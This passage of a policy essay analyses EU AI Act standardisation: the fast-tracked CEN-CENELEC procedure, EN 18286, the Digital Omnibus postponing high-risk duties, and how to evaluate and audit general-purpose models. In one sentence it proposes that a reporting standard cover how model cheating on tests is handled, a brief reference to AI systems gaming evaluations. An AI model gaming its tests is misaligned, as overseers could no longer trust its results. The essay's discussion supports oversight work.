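CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedure. If national bodies supported a draft at the enquiry stage, there would be no formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee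 feared the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

Under the faster procedure, a standard can gain legal force before reviewers' objections to it are answered, much as the *Reactor Safety Study* was published without changes from its last reviewers. Publishing a usable standard and improving it later may still be better than having none, but the presumption of conformity applies from the first version. A fixed date for the second version would limit how long any flaws in the first have legal effect.

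The first standard to be completed is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it sets requirements for how organizations that provide AI systems define, run and maintain a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption of conformity it gives covers Article 17, the Act's article on quality management.

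A company can therefore have a presumptively lawful system for managing its tests before there is an agreed way to run them. Such a system is still useful because it records who tested what and who approved the result, which makes errors easier to trace. However, these records do not make the AI system safer if the test is bad.

Other standards are some way behind. The draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard reached the same stage on 7 May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date. EN 18286 took 94 days to go from adoption to legal effect. If the cybersecurity standard keeps to its schedule and takes as long, it will have legal force in mid-April 2027, leaving companies about seven and a half months before the first high-risk duties apply. This estimate may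 be optimistic, because the Commission may need longer to assess a more technical standard, and the program has missed its dates before.

### Moving the dates

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them. Duties for the uses in Annex III now begin 16 months later than planned, on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products begin a year later than planned, on 2 August 2028.

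The Commission first proposed tying the dates to its own decision that adequate standards or other support were available. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates this proposal to 19 November 2025. The Annex III duties would have applied six months after the decision and the Annex I duties twelve months after. If the decision came too late, they would have applied anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

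Parliament and the member states kept these backstop dates in the final law but removed the trigger, which would have let a Commission decision bring the dates forward. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the support was ready, the Annex III rules would have applied from 1 September, three months earlier than they now will. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have been too late to bring the Annex III date forward, and one after 2 August 2027 would have changed neither date.

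The trigger made some sense because it would have linked the duty to the means of complying with it. But it would have given companies only six months' notice and left the Commission to judge its own preparations. Companies whose experts write the standards would also have had a reason to draft slowly, since delay could have postponed their own obligations. Fixed dates remove most of that incentive. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Companies might reasonably question that advice, since the EU has already moved the dates once because the standards weren't ready.

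Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not plan for requirements nobody had translated into technical terms. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. The European Union accepts much of this argument in the recitals, the part of a law that explains the reasons for it, citing the late standards, the slow creation of national authorities and the risk that costs would rise significantly. Another concern was that countries might have read the requirements differently and enforced them unevenly.

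Opponents of a delay could reply that the requirements had been public since July 2024 and that companies can comply without a standard. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules. They asked lawmakers to keep the delay short and to consider leaving some duties, such as transparency, on the original timetable.

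The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company that brings a recruitment tool to market in November 2027 may therefore be able to sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change.

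The case for delay is good where compliance depends on measurement, as with accuracy or robustness, but poor for duties such as keeping records or giving users instructions. Postponing both kinds of duty was simpler but went further than the missing standards justified. The US rule on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) for new reactors is a better model because the duty is fixed and only its scope depends on which standards are ready. The EU could have started the duties for high-risk systems on time and let each new standard add detail.

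### Enforcement without protocols

That delay does not apply to general-purpose models. Their providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

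The Commission has these powers, but there is no harmonized standard for evaluating the models. As of October 2026 it had not requested one, according to the European Parliament note. It therefore cannot write common specifications either, because Article 41 allows them only after the Commission has asked the standards bodies for a standard.

In the meantime the Commission points to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. For models with systemic risk, signatories promise rigorous evaluations and, in many cases, outside evaluators. Under the code, results should be valid within the test, carry over to other settings and be reproducible. Weidinger and colleagues found AI testing lacking in similar qualities. But the code sets no pass mark, and each company defines its own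 levels of acceptable risk, so in practice the code gives a legal role to company policies like those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Providers can rely on the code to show that they comply, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. Those who do not follow it must show that their own approach is adequate. The Act originally let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but the Digital Omnibus removed that power on the ground that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The Commission has not yet requested the standards that might replace the code.

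Without official evaluation standards, some violations are much easier to prove than others. The Commission would hardly need an official protocol to object if a provider released a powerful model without testing its cyber capabilities at all. Its case would be weaker if the provider had tested the model and the Commission merely preferred another scoring rule. In the pesticide cases, the EU courts let the Commission act on new knowledge before the bee guidance was adopted, but the General Court would not let EFSA treat the draft guidance as binding. A provider could use the General Court's reasoning to challenge a fine that depended on one unofficial test.

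The EU postponed rules for recruitment software until standards were ready while enforcing rules for the most powerful models without them. This difference is defensible, though it may seem perverse. Only a few companies make these models, so the Commission can question each one in detail, and the possible harm is much greater. A model may also be obsolete before a standard for testing it is finished. The Commission does not license models in advance, so an imperfect test does not automatically keep a product off the market.

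Waiting to request standards is harder to defend, because rules for reporting a test can remain useful even though particular test questions quickly become outdated. A standard could require developers to disclose the tools and number of attempts a model had, and to report results under each reasonable way of handling cheating. Such a standard would have been as useful for GPT-5.6 Sol as for a model released two years later.

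### Who approves the assessor

Even after a method is approved, someone has to apply it competently. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system. Biometric systems are the main exception. A provider of a biometric system may assess it if the provider fully applies harmonized standards, but where none exist, it must go to a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to do assessments. A missing standard therefore leads to more outside scrutiny, but the notified body would lack agreed methods just as the provider does.

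Designation of assessment bodies has also been slow. Under the European Union's amending law, bodies already designated under product safety laws may assess AI in those products, subject to conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products apply. This interim arrangement helps companies that want an early assessment, but bodies that want to continue this work will need designation under the AI Act. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment needed before sale for some systems it directly supervises, including certain systems from companies that also make the underlying model.

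US states have put more emphasis on auditors. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has opted for a registry of auditors. Required audits may not be informative unless a public body specifies what auditors must test. Otherwise, auditors will have to choose a method themselves, probably in negotiation with the company paying them. A registry shows companies and the public who may do the work, but it does not ensure that those auditors use good tests. Its value also depends on whether the state checks auditors' competence and independence or only records their names.

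US federal guidance would not settle which method to use. El Filali and Bedar note that the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, calls for documented test sets and metrics but avoids prescribing how much evaluation is enough. Two auditors could both follow it carefully and reach different verdicts.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves even more to the companies. President Trump and six firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that an outside auditor with good access could find problems a company has missed. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a signatory that disliked its auditor's methods or conclusions could find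 another.
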